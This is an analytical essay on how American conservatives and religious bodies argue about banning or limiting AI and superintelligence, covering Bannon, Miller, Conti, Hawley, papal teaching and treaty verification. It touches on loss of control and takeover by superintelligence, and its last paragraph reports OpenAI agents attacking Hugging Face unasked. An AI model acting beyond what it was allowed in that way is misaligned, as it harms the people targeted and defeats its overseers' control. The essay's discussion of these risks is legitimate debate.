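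The Luddites wanted rules about wages, quality and training, not the abolition of machines. They also had good reason to worry about their own prospects, since machines eliminated the croppers' trade within a generation, though later generations of textile workers lived better.

Conservatives who argue for stopping or refusing AI want quite different things. Some would stop superintelligence but keep other AI. Some would also refuse chatbots, because they talk. Others want each community to decide which tools to allow.

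### Stopping superintelligence

Steve Bannon's case against AI rests mainly on who is building it. In June 2025 he told his podcast audience that "the most irresponsible people" were directing the greatest change in human history, according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). He said they wanted money, power and eternal life, and did not believe in the foundations of the Judeo-Christian West, and he concluded, "It must be stopped." Six months later, in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he treated AI as a question of self-government and asked whether "the tech bros" or the American people would run the country.

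Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's podcast, describes the builders' aims in terms of transhumanism, which he calls a quest "to go beyond the human", according to Blaze Media. That definition is broad enough to include a machine meant to surpass people at everything, even if nobody ever connects it to a human body.

The argument that the people building AI can't be trusted could justify replacing them as easily as stopping the work. According to Compact, Bannon has endorsed partial nationalization of the AI companies, which would give the government a profit from their growth.

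Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, told the 2025 National Conservatism Conference that superintelligence "would ruin everything", and published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). His argument doesn't depend on the builders' character. Developers train a model on data instead of writing it line by line, so nobody can check it the way a programmer checks code. Miller said that reading a leading model's trillion or more connection weights aloud would take about 130,000 years. He put the chance that superintelligence would soon wipe out humanity at well over 50 percent, and said most safety experts put it at 20 percent or more. Those experts chose their field partly because they were worried. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent.

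Miller had noticed that the prospect of extinction doesn't move many listeners, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if everyone survived. He predicted that children would learn their values from tutors trained by Bay Area companies, young people would prefer a tireless artificial lover to a spouse, and developers would worship what they had made. His most developed argument was that superintelligence would take any new jobs as well as the old ones, because it would learn them faster than people could. Families would then live on welfare funded by the AI companies and would depend on those companies' willingness to keep paying.

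Miller's reasoning about jobs establishes what machines could do, but not what they would cost. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in the operating room. People might likewise keep jobs while computer chips were scarce, because the chips would be worth more in other work. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on, and wages would probably fall as chips got cheaper. Miller may therefore be right that people would become dependent, even if he is wrong that they would be permanently unemployed.

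Miller would end the development of superintelligence everywhere but keep narrow AI. He advises a company whose matchmaking software pairs people who want marriage and children. He wants strict laws and treaties to enforce the ban, backed by a campaign to ostracize anyone who tries to build superintelligence.

The statement Bannon signed is milder than his own rhetoric. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on AI, organized the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered on October 22. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and with "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers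 and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists several signers from the right or from evangelical churches, including Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Mark Beall, who once worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. Moore wants powerful tools to cure diseases, and wants them quickly, but he objects to autonomous machines smarter than people, and only to those.

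Dean Ball objects, according to Marketing AI Institute, that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If he is right, the Statement's conditional ban is in effect permanent. A signer could answer that researchers can study weaker systems first, and that the ban should stay if they can't learn to control those. The definition of superintelligence, which Hardin gives as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, is a bigger problem for anyone drafting a law. Regulators would have to act before there was such a system to test, so they would need to regulate something they could measure, such as the computing power used in training.

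The institute also commissioned a poll, in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who favored unregulated development, but someone can want regulation and still want America to race.

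AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that Bannon joined progressives, labor unions and faith groups in a longer declaration of principles in March 2026. The same institute then organized the Pro-Human Assembly, which drew nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom on September 15. Bannon told them "We're not doomers," but he would not give the companies "carte blanche", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who spoke before him, was about to introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

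One Compact essay argues that this makes Bernie Sanders, America's best-known socialist, the real conservative, since a conservative prefers the devil he knows and superintelligence is the ultimate devil nobody knows. That is a fair use of Burke, but many conservatives also see a powerful new federal agency as a familiar danger. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a writer who helped Glenn Beck write a book on the subject shares nearly all of Sanders's fears but hesitates to call for regulation, because he thinks sweeping rules usually cause more trouble than they cure.

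Republican leaders rejected a halt. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China pull ahead and that companies, not Congress, should police safety. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Neither man addressed Miller's claim that an American superintelligence would be just as deadly as a Chinese one. Trump denies the danger, and Johnson assumes that the country that builds superintelligence first would be able to control it.

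Brad Littlejohn gave a more careful reply after the 2025 conference in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. He argued that a conservative can condemn the companies' business model, or the transhumanism behind it, without condemning the technology, which people can still steer "for now". His distinction is a good answer to Bannon, whose complaint is about the people in charge, but a weaker one to Miller, who thinks nobody, however decent, could steer a superintelligence.

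*Silicon Rebellion*, by a co-founder of an AI start-up, calls for almost the opposite of a halt. It also warns of concentrated power, but its remedy is to spread AI so widely that neither a few companies nor one country controls it. That might weaken the people Bannon calls oligarchs, but it would also make a ban on superintelligence nearly impossible to enforce if the most capable models ran on ordinary machines.

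### Refusing machines that talk

Gregory Conti, who teaches political philosophy at Princeton, thinks most critics worry too much about what AI may become and too little about what it already is. He writes in Compact that classical and Christian thinkers distinguished human beings by their unique relationship to the word, and that people come to know each other through the words they choose. He asks readers to imagine finding a dead grandmother's letters and then learning that she could have used a chatbot, which would mean they could never again be sure that any sentence was hers.

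Conti then argues that individuals can't escape this by declining to use AI. He borrows the legal scholar David Grewal's term "network power", which describes how a new standard can push out alternatives that most people prefer. Congress never required anyone to own a smartphone, but many jobs and schools now do in practice. Professors have stopped assigning essays because so many students cheat with AI, so honest students no longer get to write them either. Conti concludes that either everyone will effectively have to use AI or nobody will live with it.

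He would limit the spread of "anthropomorphic" AI (models that imitate human personality, feeling and thought) wherever it competes with human writers and artists, and he would end the pursuit of superintelligence. He cites human cloning as a precedent, since laws and social custom have tightly restricted it even though scientists have the skills to do it. He does not object to technologies such as better solar panels, and he rejects the charge of Luddism because earlier machines made one kind of work more efficient, while developers expect AI to surpass people in thought itself.

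Conti wants "rejection, not regulatory fiddling". He shares the accelerationists' premise that regulators are incompetent and biased, and argues that conservatives therefore can't let AI spread now and trust regulators to fix it later. The argument has some force, since a flat ban leaves officials less to decide than a licensing system does, but Conti's ban isn't flat. Somebody would have to rule on customer-service programs, predictive text and translation software, and he names no agency or penalty. Enforcing his ban would also be more intrusive than enforcing one on superintelligence, which a government could look for in large data centers. Officials could stop companies from selling chatbots, but people can already run conversational models on a laptop, and stopping that would require searching their computers.

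A conservative who agrees with George Gilder that machines don't think can easily answer Conti's first premise by saying that a program that arranges words without meaning anything by them hasn't taken language away from human beings. This addresses the worry about humanity's place in the cosmos but not the one about the grandmother's letters, because people can doubt who wrote a text whether or not the machine understands it. Rules requiring companies to mark AI-generated text would reduce that doubt and be less burdensome than a ban, though a determined cheat could remove the mark.

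James Pethokoukis accused Conti of leaving the free-enterprise tradition, but Conti argues that the tradition supports him. David Hume thought that property rights would serve no purpose if nature supplied everything in abundance. If superintelligence created such abundance and governments paid everyone an income, Conti argues, wages would no longer decide who gets what, and capitalism would end. This is a good argument against superintelligence, but it gives free-marketeers no reason to reject today's chatbots, which compete for customers like any other product.

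Compact's earlier call for a "jihad", from spring 2023, starts from concern about jobs. The term "jihad" comes from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity destroys its thinking machines and forbids building more. The essay proposes an indefinite ban on advanced AI in both office and manual work. Private employers could no longer decide on their own to automate a job. National codes would list which systems each industry could use, and only national lawmakers could change them. The codes would be stricter for more general and humanlike systems, and preventing AGI would be an explicit aim. The ban would exempt existing data analysis, specialized laboratory and factory systems, and whatever defense AI America needed to keep up with its rivals.

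This proposal is the closest of the group to what the historical Luddites wanted. The croppers also asked the national legislature for trade-by-trade rules on which machines an employer could use. It also has the same problem, because an industry that can't automate has to compete with foreign firms that can. The essay accepts lower productivity in exchange for social peace and hopes for international standards. The defense exception is harder to contain. The essay would limit it to specialized systems, but the models that Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled over were general ones, and a rival's progress could justify almost any expansion of the exception.

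### Choosing tools as the Amish do

Brian Boyd's "Amistics" would ban very little nationally. His model is the Amish, who ask whether things like roller skates or power tools fit their community's rule of life, the Ordnung, before accepting them. Boyd complains in The New Atlantis that most Americans adopt a technology first and then commission studies of the damage. He wants people to decide what kind of life they are trying to lead before they choose their tools, knowing that gaining each new power means losing an old one. Different communities would choose differently, and some might want more AI than they have now.

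Families, congregations, school boards and groups of friends would handle enforcement. A parent finds it easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends don't have one either. Boyd also wants developers to stop trying to build one wise chatbot for everyone. They could instead build several, each trained in a single tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. A general chatbot could decline some moral questions until the user specified a tradition. The only thing Boyd would flatly prohibit is weapons that choose their own targets, and even there he would settle for a rule that lets machines attack tanks and planes but not people.

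Conti's account of network power is the most serious conservative objection to Boyd, since it implies that a community can't keep refusing a technology while everyone around it adopts it. The Amish are evidence that some communities can. They run profitable farms and businesses in a country built around cars, and they can do so because whole congregations refuse together. But Amish churches have sanctions that a school board lacks. Adults join by a vow, and a member who breaks the rules and won't repent faces shunning by friends and relatives. The Amish also depend on outsiders for hospitals and long car rides, and a parish that gave up chatbots would likewise depend on banks and clinics that used them.

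Boyd concedes that many of the bodies that have to decide, including public school districts, have no shared view of a good life. He suggests federalism and slowly rebuilding local communities, but these won't help a district that has to choose its software by August. Even if a town is united and votes down a data center, the company will probably build it somewhere else.

### Can one country stop alone?

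A ban on superintelligence has to work beyond America's borders, because a machine that escaped control in China would be as dangerous to Americans as one built in the United States. Sanders wants a treaty with China. Bannon wants to keep all chips and technology from reaching China and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Bannon called for this "quarantine" to come before any domestic regulation.

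If America stopped and China kept its pace, China would soon erase America's lead of perhaps seven months and continue alone. A quarantine that cut off China's chips would delay this, perhaps by years, and Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy. But Beijing is already trying to make its own chips, and nothing in Bannon's plan would give it a reason to stop.

Miller thinks China would stop by choice. He describes the two countries as racing off a cliff, and says that once both understood this, neither would be tempted to cheat. This assumes that both governments would think the risk was high. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that superintelligence ruins everyone, the low end of what Miller attributes to safety experts. Once its rival had stopped, it would still gain on average by building in secret if it valued world dominance at more than a quarter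 of what it would lose in the ruin. At 50 percent it would have to value dominance more than survival, so Miller's own estimate does remove most of the temptation.

A government has less reason to stop if it suspects that its rival is still building AGI, because it would face the danger of ruin anyway and holding back would mostly add the danger of losing. So a ban would depend on inspections even if both governments sincerely wanted it.

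People who favor a treaty mostly accept this. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for real monitoring and strict enforcement, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An essay in Persuasion proposes an American ban and an international "trust but verify" agreement. It also warns that within a few years, building superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor the work.

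Ronald Reagan, who liked to say "trust but verify," left conservatives a precedent for verifying limits on AI. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Soviet inspectors then lived for years in Utah, near a factory that had made missile motors, while Americans watched a plant in Russia. No world government supervised them, so a nationalist who distrusts the United Nations could accept the same arrangement for data centers.

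An agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence would be uncomfortable for conservatives. Bannon wants Chinese nationals out of American laboratories, but mutual inspection would probably bring some Chinese officials in. Compliance would also be harder to verify than it was with missiles, which inspectors can count, because a data center looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or serving a bank. The United States withdrew from Reagan's missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and anyone who distrusts Beijing will expect China to cheat too. Countries outside the agreement would be a further problem. If Washington and Beijing forbade them to build superintelligence and punished those that tried, the result would look a lot like the international authority that conservatives fear, even without a formal institution.

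A purely national halt would probably hold only while China remained behind. Once China caught up, the halt's supporters would have to accept inspectors or start building again. Unusually for the right, Compact's 2023 essay acknowledged this early, predicting that Washington and Beijing would manage the danger together, much as the great powers have managed nuclear weapons.

### An alliance with people they distrust

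Most of the technical arguments for a halt come from a secular movement that few conservatives belong to. It includes effective altruists and the "rationalists", a largely Bay Area community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the danger seriously. They paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. They did not win over the public, which ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI in research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety.

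Bannon and Beck offer the safety movement large audiences who already dislike the technology companies, and the movement offers them researchers who can explain what might go wrong. Both sides agree that the companies are racing toward something nobody knows how to control, and that executives should not decide alone whether to continue. The Center for AI Safety, which warned about extinction in a 2023 open letter, welcomed the Statement on Superintelligence for drawing major figures from both the left and the right.

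They mix less easily in person. Spitfire News described a meeting of Humans First, a group Joe Allen helps organize. Some in the audience wore merchandise for New York's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and all three organizers who spoke had backgrounds in left-wing activism. Allen, who voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and did not speak.

Miller's talk caused friction with rationalists, whom he had named among the people who treat superintelligence as a new god. When he posted the text on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, Kaj Sotala commented that he had expected to support it but found that it demonized much of the safety community. He added that conservatives who believed Miller would discount the people who knew most about the problem. Miller replied that technical safety research is often "safety-washing", which makes companies look responsible while they continue development.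 Miller's complaint is plausible, because a company can point to its safety team as a reason to continue. But if conservatives ostracized everyone who works on superintelligence, they would ostracize insiders like Evan Hubinger, whose public warnings are some of the best evidence they have.

Conservatives have several reasons to distrust effective altruism. Its calculations leave little room for special duties to family, church or nation, and many conservatives dislike the international controls on AI that some of its members favor. Its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to Democrats before a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The movement also places its people in government jobs, so to many on the right it looks like the unelected elite they have been campaigning against.

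These are good reasons to check the movement's claims and ask who pays for its research, but they don't show that the claims are false. According to Nicastro, the White House and its allies attributed any doubt about unrestrained AI to effective altruism in September 2026. Effective altruism doesn't explain the doubts of Bannon, or of the Trump allies who had asked in May for government testing of powerful models.

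A deeper disagreement is over whether to build superintelligence if researchers learn how to make it safe. It has not yet caused much trouble because they haven't succeeded. Many effective altruists expect a safe superintelligence to cure diseases and end poverty, and they want a delay so that researchers can get it right. The Statement allows for this, since its prohibition ends once scientists and the public are satisfied. Miller calls superintelligence evil and a false god, and he would want to stop it even if engineers proved that it would obey.

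## How religious doctrine is turned into positions on AI

Geoffrey Miller's complaint that superintelligence is a false god is religious, and many Christian conservatives also judge AI by their beliefs about God. They draw on four doctrines: that God made human beings in his image, that he gave them dominion over the rest of creation, that worshipping something people have made is idolatry, and that work has dignity. All four are much older than computers, so using any of them to justify a law about AI takes further argument, and churches and politicians often leave out part of it.

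### The image of God

Genesis doesn't explain what it means for people to bear God's image. Theologians have often located the image in reason, which is awkward now that machines do things that used to count as reasoning. The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) is the public-policy body of the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the country. Its guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), avoids the difficulty by basing human worth on what God has declared about people, not on what they can do.

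On the Baptist view, a machine that beat everyone at everything would have no more moral standing than a calculator, and a person with severe dementia keeps full moral standing. Gregory Conti's case against machines that talk is easier to undermine, because it depends on only humans having language. No advance in AI could refute the Baptist position. But it will persuade only people who accept the revelation behind it, and they can't use it to predict what machines will be able to do.

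The commission first applied the doctrine to AI on April 11, 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. It released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington, at an event where its president, Russell Moore, appeared with a national-security expert (Strode, 2019, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*). About 65 evangelicals initially endorsed the statement, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologian Wayne Grudem (Christianity Today, 2019). Each of its twelve articles lists what the signers affirm and what they deny.

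Three of the articles use the doctrine that people are made in God's image to limit the role of AI. In the third, the signers accept AI as an aid to moral decisions but deny that people can hand over responsibility for them, since God will judge only people for what they and their tools do. The tenth applies this to war and requires "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables. In the eleventh, the signers say God gave the authority to govern only to human beings, so nobody should delegate it to AI, however advanced.

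"Oversight or review" is a weaker condition than it sounds, because review can come after a strike. A weapon that chose its own target might comply as long as an officer examined the record the next day. Brian Boyd's proposed ban on machines that choose to attack people is much stricter. The rule about governing also leaves a gap, because a tax agency that uses software to recommend whom to audit hasn't formally delegated anything, even if its staff accept every recommendation.

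The doctrine also supports denying AI legal personhood, as Idaho and Utah have done by law. A legislator can support such a law without religious reasons, because it also stops a company from blaming its software for something the company did.

### Dominion

People who want to build usually emphasize the first chapter of Genesis, where God tells human beings to subdue the earth and rule its animals. People who want limits usually emphasize the second chapter, where he puts Adam in a garden to work it and take care of it.

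The 2019 statement describes the development of AI as a demonstration of human creativity and says that using it as God intends obeys his command to steward creation. It calls advances in medical AI expressions of "common grace", the kindness that God shows to everyone, believer or not. So dominion gives someone who could build a system that diagnoses cancer earlier a religious reason to do it, not just permission.

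The signers also derive a prohibition from the doctrine of dominion, and it matters more for AGI than either of the usual readings of that doctrine. In their first article, they say that God entrusted dominion "solely to humanity" and deny that any technology should usurp it. By this reasoning, people may use technology to help them exercise dominion, but they may not hand dominion over to it. An AGI that ran the economy and made the important public decisions would have taken over humanity's role, even if it were kind and nobody worshipped it.

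The last article of "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" seems to conflict with the first, which says technology should never be used to usurp the dominion God gave humanity. The last article predicts that AI will "far surpass many human abilities", yet it expresses no fear of the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as the bearer of his image. The two articles can be reconciled if bearing God's image doesn't depend on having dominion, since people could then lose control of the world and still bear his image.

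Trusting in God's plan doesn't mean believing that any particular civilization will survive. Christians kept that trust through the fall of Rome and the Black Death. But readers could easily mistake the article for a guarantee against catastrophe, and anyone who did would see little point in spending money on AI safety.

### Idolatry

The signers also deny that AI is worthy of "hope, worship, or love". Conservatives accuse people of idolatry for hoping to build something godlike or for giving a machine the devotion they owe to God.

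Some AI builders have invited the charge of idolatry. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church in 2015 to develop a godhead based on AI. The Internal Revenue Service gave it the same tax exemption as other churches. That was the correct decision, because the First Amendment protects the worship of false gods as well as the true one. Idolatry is therefore a poor basis for legislation. A senator who thinks AGI is an idol needs another reason to restrict it, such as harm to children or the concentration of power, and a court will consider only that reason.

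The biblical case against idols also applies poorly to AGI. Isaiah mocks a carpenter who burns half a log to cook his dinner and bows down to the other half. He mocks him because the idol is powerless, but people fear AGI because it might be able to do nearly everything. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, adjusts the argument by saying that AI might be more seductive than the old idols. The Psalms describe idols as having mouths that cannot speak, while AI can speak, or seem to.

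Religious doctrine applies most directly to chatbots already on sale. One practical case in the ERLC guide is about a lonely teenage boy who has become attached to a chatbot and discusses sex and self-harm with it. The guide advises his parents to share access to his devices, use parental controls and find professional help. It says taking the device away may be necessary but won't be enough, because he turned to the chatbot for lack of friends. It therefore also recommends that adults in the church spend time with him.

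They are harder on preachers who let AI write their sermons. They argue that studying the text is supposed to change the preacher, so even a good sermon fails at part of its purpose if he didn't work for it. Leon Kass's council made a similar argument about athletes and drugs.

### Work and the American covenant

In Genesis, Adam has work before the Fall, and it becomes painful afterward. Readers could conclude that automating only the drudgery would relieve part of the curse, but that automating all work would deprive people of something they had even in Eden.

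The 2019 statement accepts AI that helps people work, but says humanity should not use it to move toward "lives of pure leisure", even if society became rich enough to allow them. It counts unpaid service as work and rejects measuring a person's worth by economic contribution. It asks churches to help people who lose their jobs, and employers and governments to invest in developing people's abilities.

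The signers don't ask anyone to save particular jobs. A truck driver who lost his job to a self-driving truck, then looked after his grandchildren and ran a food bank, would be doing everything they ask, though they don't explain how he would pay his rent.

First Things' *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* goes much further. It appeared soon after the pope's encyclical on AI, and its author is a Republican senator, identifiable as Josh Hawley from the hearings and legislation he describes as his own. He begins with the Puritans who sailed on the *Arbella* in 1630 and agreed to live together under God's laws. Their leader, John Winthrop, distinguished the liberty to do what is good from the license to do as one pleases. Hawley argues that the country's great economic reforms applied the same distinction. In his account, the Homestead Act gave settlers land to work for themselves, and the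 eight-hour day recognized that a worker's time belongs to God before it belongs to his employer.

Hawley concludes that AI must help workers rather than replace them. He would give commercial drivers every technological aid but keep them in their jobs. He wants workers to have rights over how their companies use AI and would reserve some jobs for people, including dispensing medication, giving personal counsel and arguing in court. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks paying people to do nothing degrades them. He would also ban new data centers unless their builders supplied their own power and protected local water and electricity rates.

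The history is shaky. Winthrop's remarks on liberty come from a 1645 speech, fifteen years after the voyage, in which he defended the authority of magistrates and told the colonists that true liberty meant submitting to it. His colony had also capped the wages of carpenters and bricklayers, which makes it an odd model for a politics of "the worker and his wages".

Hawley could drop his appeal to the Puritans and keep his conclusion, but he would still have to assume that most people can live out a calling only through a paid job, which the doctrine doesn't establish. That may well be true of many people, but it wouldn't settle his own example of dispensing medication. If a machine made fewer mistakes than pharmacists do, keeping the pharmacists would mean that some patients, who also bear God's image, would die from mistakes the machine would have avoided.

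Hawley also disagrees with the Southern Baptists about what AI is. He calls it a tool that is "not inherently anything", although he also writes that, left to itself, it will "choose the appetite". The ERLC researchers argue that AI is never neutral, because it pushes its users toward efficiency and convenience whatever its makers intend. On Hawley's view, the law can concentrate on who owns AI and what they do with it, but if the Baptists are right, even a well-meaning company's chatbot may need limits.

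### What religious bodies asked for

In June 2023 delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They complained that companies often build technology merely to maximize profit and efficiency, even when this harms human dignity. They resolved to approach AI with hope "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection", and called on leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use it with "the utmost care and discernment".

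ERLC (2023) described the convention as the first national denomination to adopt a definitive statement on AI ethics and promised to make the statement central to the commission's advocacy. The resolution commits Southern Baptists to the view that regulation is legitimate, but almost any politician could claim to meet its standard of "care and discernment". In June 2026, delegates in Orlando adopted another resolution related to digital technology, on the importance of gathering for church in person. The drafting committee's chairman was worried about people who just watch services on YouTube, according to Baptist Press (2026).

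Two other bodies made more definite requests in 2025. The *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (June 9), from several committee chairmen of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, asked Congress for a regulatory framework based on ethical principles. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* announced that the association had joined others in asking Congress not to stop states from regulating AI. The association reasoned that people can use any technology for evil, and that good uses also have unintended consequences. This is ordinary Christian teaching about human fallibility, and it applies whether or not anyone builds an AGI.

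Only one of the evangelical appeals dealt directly with machines smarter than people. On May 21, 2025, pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez released *Christianity in the Age of AI*, an open letter to President Trump. Moore, who runs a public relations firm, had advised Trump's first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The pastors welcomed fast progress on AI for medicine and other everyday uses, but opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

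The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* reported about a dozen signers of the letter, and Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill providing protections to victims* reported 18. The signers included Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The letter is hosted on a website of the Future of Life Institute, the group that organized the Statement on Superintelligence five months later. This suggests that the pastors and the safety movement were already working together, though it doesn't show who wrote the sentence about control.

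Their request was much milder than their warning. They asked Trump to set up an advisory council, or to have an existing body bring together leaders who would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Such a council could not stop a company from training anything. They also told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence", a phrase NewsBusters quoted in the headline *‘Divine Providence’ Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say* (2025). Flattery may have been the best way to get his attention, but pastors who have told a president that God chose him to guide AI will find it awkward to criticize his guidance later.

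Religious leaders can't assume that their members share these views, and good evidence on the question is scarce. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 73 percent said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. That result doesn't show that religious people are more worried about AGI than other Americans are.

### Leo's encyclical and its American readers

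Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) describes the encyclical's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on May 15, 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later.

The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution. Leo defended private property against socialists, and defended fair wages and workers' associations against employers. American free-marketeers have favored the defense of property and populists the defense of workers, and the two groups split in much the same way over which parts of its successor to embrace.

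At the Heritage Foundation, Swanson and Richards warned against hasty regulation and then said that Leo had made "a similar point". They quoted him as writing that "it is necessary to establish adequate regulatory tools" to uphold justice and curb technology's distorting effects, but that the issue "is not limited to regulation". But Leo was saying that regulation is necessary and that people must do other things as well, which is not a warning against regulating too soon.

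Swanson and Richards treated an earlier pope in much the same way. They introduced their discussion of policy with a remark from John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on work, that technology is "undoubtedly man's ally". A sentence or so later, he warned that technology can become almost man's enemy when it takes people's jobs or the satisfaction they find in their work. Heritage's quotation stops just before this warning, which is the part that bears on AI. Swanson and Richards do worry about displaced workers elsewhere in the paper, so they may simply have wanted a short quotation.

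Hawley used the encyclical for the opposite purpose, to support limits on the technology companies. He cited Leo's call to reject the temptation to build a Tower of Babel and instead build a city that promotes human dignity. His reading is closer to Leo's words, but it doesn't establish the case for his own policies. A person can accept Leo's call without agreeing with Hawley that only humans should argue in court.

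Both sides wanted the pope as an ally, but American conservatives have long been willing to reject papal advice on economics. In 1961 National Review dismissed a social encyclical by John XXIII as "a venture in triviality". Leo met some resistance over AI even before *Magnifica Humanitas*. In November 2025 he asked the people building AI to cultivate moral discernment, and Marc Andreessen answered with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. A more thoughtful free-market critic would say that a pope's authority covers morals but not the likely effects of a law. That is a good reply to a pope who endorses a particular bill, but it has little force against the passage that Heritage quoted, where Leo asked only for "adequate" rules and left others to work out what they should be.

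### Thiel and the Antichrist

The story of Babel also suits people who fear government more than companies. In it, the whole human race unites in one language and one project, and God scatters them. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, fears a modern version of that unity. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule before the end of the world. The press soon obtained recordings.

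Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could destroy civilization. He argues that one person could come to rule the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it, and he complains that in older novels about the Antichrist, people just fall for hypnotic speeches. Paul warned the Thessalonians that destruction would come while people were saying "peace and safety", and Thiel thinks a global authority set up to control dangerous technology would use that slogan. He concludes that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

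His worry about power has some basis, because governments do use emergencies to take powers they later keep, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need some way to punish countries that broke it. But most proposals on the American right involve neither emergency powers nor a worldwide ban. An advisory council, a state law on chatbots or federal testing of new models would leave the world's governments as separate as they are now.

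Thiel's use of Paul is also doubtful. In Paul's letter, the people who say "peace and safety" are complacent, and Paul tells Christians to stay awake. His warning could apply just as easily to a president who calls the danger from AI a hoax.

Ross Douthat, a conservative Catholic columnist, gave the most effective reply in a New York Times interview with Thiel in June 2025, a few months before the lectures. He pointed out that Thiel had invested in AI, military technology and surveillance, and suggested that an Antichrist who used fear to impose order might well use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel answered that he didn't think he was doing that, but a later government could take over the tools whatever he intended. Douthat also asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated before saying yes, though a Christian who believes that people bear God's image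 should not find that question difficult.

Other parts of the Bible can support a different reading from Thiel's. In Revelation, a beast deceives the world with an image that can speak and decides who may buy and sell. *Antiqua et nova* refers to that image in its discussion of AI, though not in reply to Thiel. A reader who wants to find the Antichrist in current events can find him in a technology company about as easily as in a regulator, although Revelation should not be treated as a forecast about chatbots.

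### Would AGI stay a tool?

Christians who want to build AGI and Christians who want to stop it can both cite dominion and human dignity. They disagree about whether people would be able to direct such a machine, which is an engineering question that scripture doesn't settle. If people could direct it, building it would be a way of exercising dominion, and holding it back might mean neglecting sick people whom God also made in his image. Otherwise, building it would give away the dominion that humanity holds in trust.

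Moore and Rodriguez saw more clearly than most that their position depends on what engineers know, because they object to machines that nobody knows how to control. The signers of the 2019 statement mostly assumed that people would control AI. They wrote that it can never be a moral agent and treated it throughout as a tool that people direct. This assumption appealed to supporters of technology. Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019) complained that religious statements on technology often sound "curmudgeonly and reactionary", and praised the signers for doubting that computers could become conscious moral agents.

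Religious conservatives who doubt that AI can be a moral agent may be right, but a system without a soul or a conscience can still be out of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did something nobody had asked them to do. Under their doctrine, the people who built and ran the system are to blame for what it does, but that doesn't guarantee those people can stop it.

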